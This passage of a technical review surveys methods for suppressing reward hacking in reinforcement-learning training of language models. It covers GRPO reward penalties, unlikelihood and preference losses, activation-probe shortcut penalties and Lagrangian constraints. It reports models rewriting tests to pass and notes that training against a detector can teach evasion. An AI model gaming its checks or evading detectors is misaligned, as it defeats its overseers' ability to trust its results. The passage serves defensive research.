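| 99% | 0.0099 | 85% | 0.037 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 98% | 0.0039 |

As the behaviour's frequency rises from 50% to 99%, the GRPO update becomes about 13 times smaller on average, and the plain update 25 times smaller. GRPO still slows down severely, and its few effective updates are large and depend on single rollouts.

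Some developers leave out the division. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) names Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. Without the division, the advantages grow with the penalty, so a larger penalty speeds up the correction, but rare exceptions lose the extra weight that normalisation gives them.

Normalisation can also change where training ends. With two rollouts per group, it keeps only the sign of the reward difference (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). That paper studies a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group. With four rollouts, normalisation moved the predicted final probability of one answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. Unlike a fixed penalty, this bonus depends on the other rollouts, so the numbers do not transfer to fixed penalties.

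### When the size matters again

With three or more reward levels, the size of the penalty affects the advantages even after normalisation. Suppose a group has fourteen flagged hacks, one honest attempt that fails and one that passes:

| Penalty | Each flagged hack | Failed honest attempt | Passed honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +3.87 |
| 4.0 | −0.32 | +0.70 | +3.75 |
| 10.0 | −0.37 | +2.08 | +3.12 |
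| 100.0 | −0.38 | +2.60 | +2.69 |

Raising the penalty from 4.0 to 100.0 barely changes the advantage of a hack. It mainly affects the honest attempts. At 100.0, training reinforces an honest failure almost as much as a success, so the model learns to avoid the hack but learns little about solving the problem, and it may still fail when it tries honestly.

This happens because GRPO adds reward and penalty together before it normalises. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that rollouts with the same total therefore get the same advantage, whatever makes up that total. Flagged hacks and honest failures in the first row of the table are an example.

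Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out how this distorts a penalty's weight. The effective weight is the weight the developer set, multiplied by the standard deviation of the penalty within the group and divided by the standard deviation of the total. It therefore varies with the mix of rollouts, and changing one penalty also changes the influence of the task reward and of every other penalty.

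Girgis and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both propose normalising the task reward and the penalty separately, then adding them. In the group with fourteen hacks, the task reward alone gives a passed attempt an advantage 4.13 higher than a failed one. Neither attempt incurs the penalty, so this difference stays the same however heavily the developer weights the penalty. Normalisation cancels the amount subtracted per flag, so the penalty's strength depends instead on the weight applied after normalisation.

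In the group with fifteen hacks and one honest failure, the task reward gives each hack +0.26 and the penalty gives it −0.26 times the penalty's weight. At a weight of 1 the two cancel, at 2 the hack's advantage is −0.26, and at 3 it is −0.52. Equally weighted rewards also cancel in a group of three where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), because their normalised advantages are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues say that their method preserves a signal in this group, but that is not true with equal weights. A hack that earns the task reward exactly when it incurs the penalty produces the same pattern, so a developer has to weight the penalty more heavily than the reward.

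The experimental evidence favours separate normalisation, though it does not cover penalised hacks specifically. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format, and repeated each setting five times. Separate normalisation scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. GRPO without the division matched separate normalisation on correctness but failed to learn the format. Girgis and colleagues report that separate normalisation improved adherence to constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

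Liu and colleagues also found that weights often fail when one goal is much easier than the other, because the model optimises the easy one anyway. Giving the easier reward only when the harder goal was met worked better. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is still a form of weighting and does not resolve the conflict between the goals. Separate normalisation also cannot help when all sixteen rollouts incur the same penalty, because there is still no difference to normalise.

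### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when a penalty makes one output less likely, others must become more likely. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond the Sampled Token* that a single negative update raises the logit of every other candidate in proportion to that candidate's current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains most. Earlier work named this the squeeze effect.

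Suppose a model uses one version of a hack 60% of the time, a second version 30%, an honest solution 8% and something else 2%. One negative update on the first version, with a step size of 1, gives these probabilities:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the hack | 60% | 44.0% |
| Second version of the hack | 30% | 44.3% |
| Honest solution | 8% | 9.5% |
| Something else | 2% | 2.2% |

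The first version loses 16 percentage points, and about 14 of them go to the second, so the combined hack rate falls only from 90% to 88%. If the detector flags only the first version, the penalty mostly replaces one hack with another. If it also flags the second, later updates will reduce that version too, and the honest solution will gradually become more common.

The effect of a negative update also depends on how likely the penalised candidate is. Penalising the most likely candidate flattens the distribution, but penalising a less likely one can shift more probability to the most likely one. Early in training, when the hack is rare, penalising it therefore strengthens the usual honest behaviour. Once the hack is the most likely behaviour, penalising a failed honest attempt with a negative advantage shifts most of the probability it loses to the hack.

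Peng and colleagues use this result in a training method that penalises a token in a wrong answer more strongly when it is the model's first choice, and spreads the reinforcement of right answers over several likely tokens. Models trained this way solved more mathematics problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO, whether they had one attempt or many. The same approach might help suppress a dominant hack, whose tokens are often the model's first choice, but their experiments did not include one.

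Outputs that never appear in the sample can also undo part of the gain. *BroRL* (2025) separates the change in the total probability of correct answers into several terms. Reinforcing sampled correct answers and penalising sampled wrong ones can only raise this total, but the terms for unsampled answers can raise or lower it, depending on how concentrated the probability is among the right and wrong ones. These unsampled terms shrink as the number of rollouts per problem grows, which is a second reason, besides avoiding uniform groups, to use larger groups against a dominant behaviour.

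Penalising bad rollouts can also weaken good ones directly. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that penalising certain tokens in wrong answers makes correct answers less likely too, and proposes a weaker penalty on those tokens. Hacked and honest programs can share lines, so penalising hacks could plausibly make honest programs less likely in the same way. Honest rollouts in the same group counteract this by reinforcing the shared lines, but there are few of them when the hack dominates.

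### Experiments with wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested what negative updates can do alone. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem, and compared ordinary training with versions that used only the right answers or only the wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
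|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right and wrong answers (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |

Training on wrong answers alone achieved nearly the full gain in single attempts and, unlike the other two versions, preserved the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts. The probability taken from wrong answers evidently went to right ones often enough to produce this gain. A version that also trained on right answers, at a tenth of their usual weight, did slightly better in single attempts (76.6%) and almost as well over 256 attempts (96.7%).

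Later studies found narrower benefits. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three models. On a mathematics model similar to Zhu and colleagues' own, training on only right or only wrong answers raised the reward, but less than training on both. On a model already trained to reason, training on either kind alone harmed the model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further training, using only wrong answers produced no steady progress and eventually garbled text. They attribute this to updates that kept moving probability away from likely tokens, some of it to irrelevant ones. When trained on only right answers, the same model learned to guess the answer without working it out.

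Peng and colleagues tracked individual token probabilities and found that training only on wrong answers slowed the concentration of probability on the model's first choice but did not stop it. This qualifies Zhu and colleagues' claim that negative updates preserve diversity. The squeeze effect explains why both can be right, because penalising the first choice spreads probability to other tokens, while penalising other tokens concentrates it on the first choice.

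Tang and colleagues also multiplied the advantages of right or wrong answers by factors from 0.2 to 5. Training depended mainly on the ratio between the weights on right and wrong answers, and hardly on their absolute size. They got the best validation results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Too much weight on wrong answers made the model overcautious and slowed its learning.

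These experiments are weak evidence about strongly rewarded behaviour. A wrong answer in mathematics earns nothing, so the negative update has no reward to overcome, and an exact check identifies every mistake. A hack, however, earns its full reward whenever the detector misses it. The mathematics models also had good alternatives to which probability could shift when wrong answers were penalised. Even before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.9% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. Once a hack dominates, the most likely alternatives may be other hacks or honest attempts that fail.

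If no reward favours a useful alternative, the policy may learn to do nothing. Li and Shi trained a model of about thirty billion parameters to prove theorems, with a penalty for invalid steps and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model can avoid the penalty by attempting no steps. The coding task still rewards passing the tests, but when the model never solves a problem honestly, the group contains no successful honest attempt to reinforce.

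Negative updates stop once the mistakes no longer appear, which Zhu and colleagues consider a further advantage because it protects what the model has already learned. A penalty therefore stops reducing a hack once the hack is too rare to be sampled, even if its probability is still above zero. If the hack appears in 0.1% of samples, about 98% of groups of sixteen contain none, and the penalty has no effect on those groups.

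## Penalties placed in the loss instead of the reward

A reward penalty acts very slowly on a behaviour that already appears in almost every rollout. A developer can avoid this by adding a loss term that directly lowers the probability of the unwanted output. Some of these terms are strongest against common behaviours, and others against rare ones.

### How hard each loss pushes

In the same choice between two options, where the unwanted one has probability p, the gradient of any loss with respect to that option's logit is the loss's slope with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p).

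- A reward penalty has a constant slope, so the push is p(1 − p) per unit of reward gap.
- Log-likelihood descent minimises log p, the quantity that ordinary training on example text maximises. The slope is 1/p, and the push is 1 − p.
- Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p). The slope is 1/(1 − p), and the push is p.

The table also gives the approximate number of steps each method needs at a learning rate of 0.1. The number for the reward penalty assumes a reward gap of 1.

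| Method | Push at p = 0.99 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.01 | Steps from 99% to 50% | Steps from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 540 | 540 |
| Log-likelihood descent | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 510 | 28 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 28 | 510 |

Unlikelihood pushes a dominant behaviour down about a hundred times as hard as the reward penalty does, and nearly stops once the behaviour is rare. Log-likelihood descent starts as slowly as the reward penalty, but still pushes at almost full strength after the behaviour has almost disappeared.

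Log-likelihood descent differs from a reward penalty mainly in where its examples come from. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) derives it from the policy gradient, with a penalty of 1 for each unwanted reply. If the model generates the examples itself and an unwanted output has probability p, the average push against that output is p(1 − p), as with a reward penalty. If the developer takes the examples from a fixed file, the model keeps training on them however rare the behaviour has become.

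### Log-likelihood descent needs a stopping point

He and Glass worked with small dialogue models that gave the same dull reply, such as "I don't know", to a large share of inputs. During further training, they tracked how often each reply occurred and lowered the log-likelihood of any reply above a chosen frequency. They paired each of these updates with an ordinary update on real dialogue, which preserved the model's general ability. On Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, the most frequent reply fell from 37.4% of outputs to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the human data. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose only from 42.8 to 44.3.

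The researchers also penalised 500 hostile replies. A search algorithm looked for inputs that made each reply likely, and training lowered the reply's probability until the input no longer worked. On Switchboard, the search's success rate for these replies fell from 27.8% to 3.8%. On a separate list of similar replies, it fell from 27.6% to 13.4%, and to 2.6% when the researchers added 2,000 paraphrases to the training list. Penalising specific examples therefore generalised to related ones, but it took many variants to cover the behaviour well.

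Both procedures still did some damage, even though they stopped penalising a reply once it was rare enough. Every penalised reply ended with the token that marks the end of a sentence, so the model learned to avoid that token and produced long, ungrammatical replies. To fix this, He and Glass had to reduce the penalty on that token to a tenth of its original size. In the experiment on hostile replies, they exempted common words such as "you" and "are" from the penalty.

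Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, shows that a penalty without a stopping point can damage the model's general ability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, applied log-likelihood descent to a seven-billion-parameter model that had memorised facts about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after six updates and then worsened sharply. With further training, the model's general ability collapsed and it produced gibberish. The best time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

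Their remedy multiplies each update by the weight

2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

where π is the output's current probability, π_ref its probability under the original model, and β a constant. The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 when the output has become a hundred times rarer. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simple classifier the parameters then drift away from their starting point only logarithmically with the number of steps, whereas under plain descent they drift linearly. Combined with ordinary training on the material to keep, this was the only method that forgot 10% of the authors, by the benchmark's statistical test, while largely preserving the model's ability.

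This solves the problem only for rare outputs. The weight depends on the output's probability relative to its original value, so a behaviour that begins at 99% probability starts with a weight of 1 and a push of 0.01, the same as under plain descent.

### Unlikelihood and the choice of tokens

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When the baseline model continued a passage by always choosing the most likely word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences it produced were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The paper tests two forms of the loss. In token-level training, the model reads human text, and the loss penalises it for assigning probability to any word that has already appeared in the passage, unless that word actually comes next. In sequence-level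 training, the model writes its own continuation, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated sequence.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates, half of them on text the model had generated. It also reduced repeats in GPT-2, an existing model, from 50.6% to 4.2%. Training on the model's own output was more effective, probably because it penalises the loops the model produces. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combines the same losses with reinforcement learning.

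This method suits repetition because software can identify each repeated word. Hacks are harder to penalise this way because the same hack can be written in many ways, so any one complete program has a low probability even when the policy is nearly certain to hack. A 200-token program whose every token has a probability of 0.99 has a total probability of only 13%. An unlikelihood loss on the whole program would then produce a gradient about 15% as large as log-likelihood descent would. The developer therefore has to apply the loss to single tokens, ideally the ones where the policy commits to the hack.

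Choosing the wrong tokens to penalise is harmful, because the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on tokens with a probability near 1. These include ordinary grammar, which a reward penalty barely changes.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also objects that the token-level form can make irrelevant tokens more likely, and that it may fail to lower the probability of some tokens it penalises because the penalties interfere with each other. The second effect also appears in the earlier example of a model that uses one version of a hack 60% of the time and another 30%, if a detector flags both versions. The table shows one update with a step size of 1, first with a separate unlikelihood term for each version and then with a single term for their combined probability.

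| Output | Before | Separate terms | One combined term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the hack | 60% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Second version of the hack | 30% | 39.2% | 30.0% |
| Honest solution | 8% | 10.5% | 22.2% |
| Something else | 2% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

With separate terms, the second version becomes more common even though the loss penalises it, because it gains most of the probability the first version loses. The combined term moves that probability to outputs outside the flagged set, and the honest solution becomes nearly three times as common. A developer who knows several tokens that begin a hack should therefore penalise their total probability rather than each token separately.

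### Preference losses with the hack as the rejected answer

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. To use it as a penalty, a developer puts an honest solution in the first place and a hack in the second. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and Δ is the change since the reference model in the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight βσ(−βΔ). This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap between the answers grows.

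With only two options, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. DPO's initial push on the hack's logit is therefore β/2 whether p is 0.99 or 0.01. Each preference pair also includes the honest alternative, which a policy that hacks 99% of the time would rarely sample.

Real models have many more possible outputs, and DPO does not control where the probability goes. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, using a 410-million-parameter model trained on pairs of assistant replies. DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected replies, as intended, but made both less likely. The log-likelihood of rejected replies fell by 26.35 and that of chosen replies by 11.90, which makes a chosen reply about 150,000 times less likely. The model's most likely outputs gained probability instead.

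Mouiche and Bahi attribute the damage to continuing to push down replies that are already improbable. They multiply the rejected reply's term by a gate, σ(50(s − 0.10)), where s is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and under 0.01 when s is close to zero. With the gate, chosen replies gained 1.17 in log-likelihood, and unrelated replies lost 1.42 instead of 27.55. The gap between chosen and rejected replies grew by 8.48, compared with 14.45 under plain DPO. Cal-DPO, an existing variant that ties the gap to a fixed target, also raised the log-likelihood of chosen replies, by 1.03.

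Papers disagree about why chosen answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) points out that the squeeze effect cannot fully explain this drop, because the positive update on the chosen answer counteracts it. The paper proves that the drop occurs when the model represents the two answers similarly. If so, pairing a hack with an honest program that shares most of its lines could be a poor choice. Returning to a reward penalty might not avoid the problem, since *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* found it under GRPO too.

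### Competing with the reward

None of these experiments rewarded the unwanted output while the loss pushed it down. In reinforcement training, a hack still earns its reward, and the two-option model shows how large the loss term has to be. Suppose a hack has probability p and earns 3.0 more than the alternative, and the loss term has weight w. In the plain update, the reward raises the hack's logit in proportion to 3.0 × p(1 − p).

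The unlikelihood penalty lowers the logit for hacking in proportion to w × p, where w is the penalty's weight and p is the probability of hacking. Training settles at p = 1 − w / 3.0, where the penalty balances the upward push from the reward. The model hacks 50% of the time with w = 1.5 and 10% with w = 2.7. The rate approaches zero only when w is 3.0 or more.

Log-likelihood descent on a fixed set of examples lowers the logit in proportion to w × (1 − p), where p is the hack's probability. This balances the reward at p = w / 3.0, but the balance is unstable: with w = 1.5, a hack that starts below 50% dies out and one that starts above 50% takes over. The same loss term can therefore keep a new hack rare but fail to suppress an established one.

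In both cases, reliable suppression requires a weight equal to the whole reward gap, which is also the break-even penalty for a perfect detector. Moving the penalty into the loss can make suppression much faster, but it does not reduce the penalty needed to outweigh the reward. The exact numbers would differ under GRPO, which rescales the reward.

### What a loss term requires

A reward penalty needs only a number for each finished rollout. The number can come from a test run, a human reviewer or another company's model, and training doesn't depend on how it was produced. Log-likelihood descent and unlikelihood training need the unwanted text itself, labelled precisely enough that they don't also suppress the ordinary words around it. Preference losses also need a good answer to the same prompt, which may not exist if the model cannot solve the problem honestly.

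A developer without labelled text can add the detector's own score to the loss if the score is differentiable, because the training algorithm can then calculate how each parameter affects it. A probe on the model's activations gives such a score. But optimising directly against a detector can teach a model to evade it.

### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang use a signal from inside the model without differentiating through it. Their method, Advantage Modification, measures how strongly a rollout activates the model's representation of taking a shortcut and lowers the rollout's reward accordingly. Despite its name, the method makes this change before GRPO calculates the advantages.

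To find the representation, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure and the other describes doing the task properly. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each sentence, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a direction, and projecting onto it ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. In the coding task, a hack scored higher on this projection than a non-hack about 97% of the time.

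During training, the method standardises the scores within each group, giving every rollout a value z, which is positive if its shortcut score is above the group's average. Rollouts with a negative z keep their reward, so that a very low score brings no bonus. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two penalties of strength α:

additive: reward − αz

multiplicative: reward × (1 − ασ(z))

The paper describes the measurement as taken at the last token of the prompt. All rollouts in a group share that prompt, so their scores would be identical and the penalty would always be zero. The measurement presumably includes the model's answer, as it does in the paper's analysis of hacking rollouts.

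Wu and Tang trained two small models on the coding task in which a model can rewrite the tests. They compared their method with a penalty from a judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and with removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations during rollouts. They measured hacking when the model could rewrite the tests and problem-solving when it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
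|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative version also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. When trained with the tests protected throughout, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% and Llama solved 6.8%, so the method recovered most of the lost ability. The method left substantial hacking in every model.

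The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. On Phi-4-mini, raising α from 1 to 2 in the multiplicative version cut the hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, and larger values made little further difference. The break-even rule suggests why. Suppose all the hacks in a group have one shortcut score and all the failed honest attempts have a lower one. A hack earns 3.5 before the penalty and a failed honest attempt keeps its 0.5. The hack's reward then becomes:

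| Group | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hacks, 8 failed honest attempts | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 15 hacks, 1 failed honest attempt | 2.98 | 1.53 | −0.45 |

Only the multiplicative penalty with α = 2 puts the hack below the honest failure. The additive penalty weakens as hacks become more common, because each hack is closer to the group's average.

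With α = 2, the multiplicative factor is negative for every rollout that scores above the average, so an honest solution with a slightly raised score loses its entire reward. This did little harm in practice. When the researchers trained Phi-4-mini with the tests protected, it solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without. The penalty has a more serious limitation when a group contains only hacks. The score compares rollouts with each other, so hacks that score below the average keep their full reward and GRPO reinforces them.

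The advantage over the judge is modest, at 6.7 and 8.5 percentage points. Wu and Tang also chose α by testing several values on one of the two models. They attribute the judge's weaker result to its intervening only at inference time, but the judge's penalty changes the reward during training, as theirs does. A larger judge penalty might have closed the gap.

### Penalising only the faulty tokens

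GRPO's single advantage per rollout is a crude signal when the fault is one bad command in a very long attempt. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large models trained for agent tasks, describes a penalty for such cases. Rollouts in this training averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Rules flag the segments that contain malformed markup, call a tool that does not exist or give a tool invalid arguments. The treatment of the flagged tokens depends on whether the rollout as a whole did better or worse than its group:

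- In a rollout with a positive advantage, flagged tokens get an advantage of zero. Training reinforces the rest of the rollout but not the error.
- In a rollout with a negative advantage, the flagged tokens' advantage is multiplied by a constant κ greater than 1, so training pushes them down harder than the rest.

Xiaomi then rebalances the other tokens so that the total positive and total negative advantage in the batch stay the same. For example, successful rollouts might contain 900 clean tokens and 100 flagged ones, each with an advantage of +0.5. Zeroing the flagged tokens' advantage removes 50 from the positive total, and multiplying the clean tokens' advantage by 1.11 restores it. If the failed rollouts have the same mix at −0.5 and κ is 2, the flagged tokens add 50 to the negative total, and multiplying the clean tokens' advantage by 0.89 offsets this. Limits on both factors prevent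 extreme corrections, so the balance is only approximate when many tokens are flagged.

The rebalancing guards against too much negative pressure, which according to Xiaomi can make the policy increasingly random. This fits the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw when they trained a general model only on wrong answers. Xiaomi used the token-level penalties together with a length penalty, a new grading method and other changes, so it is hard to tell how much the token-level penalties contributed to the final models.

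The scheme suits errors that don't themselves earn reward. A successful hack usually has a positive advantage, so flagging its tokens would withhold reinforcement without making them less likely. Xiaomi handles hacks in its coding tasks separately, setting a rollout's reward to zero when a grader confirms that it relied on a leaked answer. In failed rollouts, the stronger push against flagged tokens is still proportional to p(1 − p) on average. With κ = 2, an error that the policy makes 99% of the time gets a push of about 0.02 per unit of advantage, compared with 0.99 under unlikelihood.

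## Experiments with simulated agents: fixed and self-adjusting penalties

The break-even penalty depends on the reward gap and the detector's error rates, and developers seldom know either before training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead limits how often the behaviour may occur, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy stays within that limit. Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots, where the simulator records every violation exactly.

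### How a self-adjusting penalty works

Each rollout gets a reward and, separately, a cost. If the cost is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the hack rate. The task is then to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The Lagrangian method, named after a standard technique in optimisation, repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on reward − λ × cost.
2. Measure the average cost of the new rollouts.
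3. Change λ by step size × (average cost − limit), without letting it fall below zero.

The penalty therefore rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose a model hacks in 79% of rollouts, the limit is 1% and the step size is 0.5. One update raises λ by 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.01) = 0.39. In the coding task with a perfect detector, the penalty has to exceed 3.0, which takes eight updates of this size if λ starts at zero.

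With a limit this low, λ rises much faster than it falls. If the hack rate takes another 50 updates to fall steadily from 79% to 1%, λ reaches about 12.9. Even with no hacks, it then falls by only 0.005 per update and needs nearly 2,000 updates to return to 3.0. An excessive penalty is harmful under GRPO because it also reinforces honest failures. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot, but with a step size of 0.05 the penalty takes 77 updates to pass 3.0. The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for this kind of training, describes the same dilemma in *Lagrangian Methods*. A large step size or starting value can leave the agent with a low reward, and a small one can let it violate the limit.

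If λ falls below the break-even point, the behaviour returns and the cycle starts again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these oscillations to the update rule. The ordinary λ is a running total of past violations, so it stays high long after they stop. Stooke and colleagues added one term that depends on the current violation, and so disappears when the violation stops, and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. These terms damped the oscillations in simulated robot tasks.

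Two 2026 papers refine this approach. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* estimates the disturbances that affect the agent's cost and compensates for them. This reduced oscillation further, though only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* compares the standard method with an augmented Lagrangian, which also makes the optimisation problem better behaved. The augmented Lagrangian kept λ steadier and reached the safety limit much sooner.

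### When a fixed penalty is equivalent to a limit

A fixed penalty can enforce the same limit if it applies only to the excess over that limit:

average reward − κ × max(0, average cost − limit)

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever κ exceeds the value of λ at the constrained optimum. The proof assumes that the problem is convex, so that it has no separate local optima, and that at least one solution is strictly below the limit.

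In the coding task, for example, a policy that hacks with probability p on a problem the model cannot solve earns 0.5 + 3p on average. If the limit is 1%, any κ above 3.0 makes p = 0.01 the best choice. With an ordinary penalty on every hack, the best policy always hacks when the penalty is 2.9 and never hacks when it is 3.1, and no penalty makes 1% the unique best rate.

*CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties, such as one proportional to the square of the excess, generally enforce a constraint exactly only as their weight approaches infinity. In the coding example, a squared penalty leaves the hack rate at 2% with a weight of 150 and at 1.1% with a weight of 1,500. Large weights also make the updates noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

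In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly because a fixed penalty on the whole constrained quantity may be unable to produce the constrained solution. They minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5, a problem whose solution is x = 0.524. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit. With a coefficient above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit by a wide margin but gives the worst value of the objective. A self-adjusting penalty found the correct solution, but only after the researchers added damping.

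This argument is weak against penalties for reward hacking, because the developer usually wants no hacks at all. With a limit of zero, every hack exceeds the limit, so the two kinds of fixed penalty are the same. In the coding example, any penalty above 3.0 then has the same optimum as the constraint. The argument is stronger for behaviour that is acceptable in moderation, such as long answers.

Training may also fail to reach the optimum, even when the penalised and constrained problems share it. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and according to *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026), without suitable conditions a penalty can create false local optima that violate the limit, or the penalty required can grow without bound.

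### Choosing a penalty in advance

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared fixed and learned penalties on six simulated robots. Each robot earned reward mainly for moving, and the researchers wanted to keep its average motor torque below 25% to make the motors last longer. They trained each robot for a million steps with several fixed penalties, and with a learned penalty weight, λ, that started at zero and rose while torque was above this limit. The critic learned to predict the penalised reward, so the penalty also guided individual actions. Each cell in the table gives the final torque and then the reward.

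| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%; 94 | 32.8%; 17 | 2.4%; 12 | 24.0%; 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%; 3,364 | 13.6%; 824 | 17.8%; 266 | 25.2%; 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%; 2,611 | 15.7%; 866 | 14.3%; 329 | 26.0%; 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 30.5%; 119 | 24.3%; 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 13.9%; −0.4 | 13.9%; −2.4 | 26.7%; 1,547 |
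| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 16.7%; 957 | 15.2%; 1,032 |

The same penalty of 0.1 worked well for the ant, left the half-cheetah with no reward and hardly changed the humanoid's torque. A penalty of 100 made the humanoid worse on both measures. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large penalty can outweigh the small rewards an agent earns early in training and trap it in a poor solution that only avoids the penalty. A penalty that starts at zero gives the agent time to learn the task first.

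With the learned penalty, torque stayed below 25% for three robots and exceeded that limit by at most 1.7 percentage points for the others. The learned penalty did badly on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty and earned almost six times as much reward that way. The comparison favours the learned penalty, because the researchers tried only two fixed values, 0.00001 and 0.1, and a good value for the half-cheetah may well lie between them. The experiment shows that one fixed value transfers badly between tasks, but not that a learned penalty would outperform a tuned fixed one.

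*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also reports fewer and smaller violations with a learned penalty weight, λ, than with small or large fixed weights. However, its agent violated the limits early in training, while λ was still low. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that results on eight tasks were highly sensitive to λ and to the chosen limit.

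Ramirez and colleagues measured how much tuning a fixed penalty needs in ordinary classification. They required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% or less with the 14 smallest coefficients and 75% or more with the six largest. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for λ, the self-adjusting coefficient, 15 of them reached the target. The classifier was then 84% accurate, compared with 74% under the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed coefficient. In another test, a search for the coefficient that would remove half of a network's parameters took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one. The self-adjusting penalty added about 5% to the running time of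 the first task and under 2% to the second.

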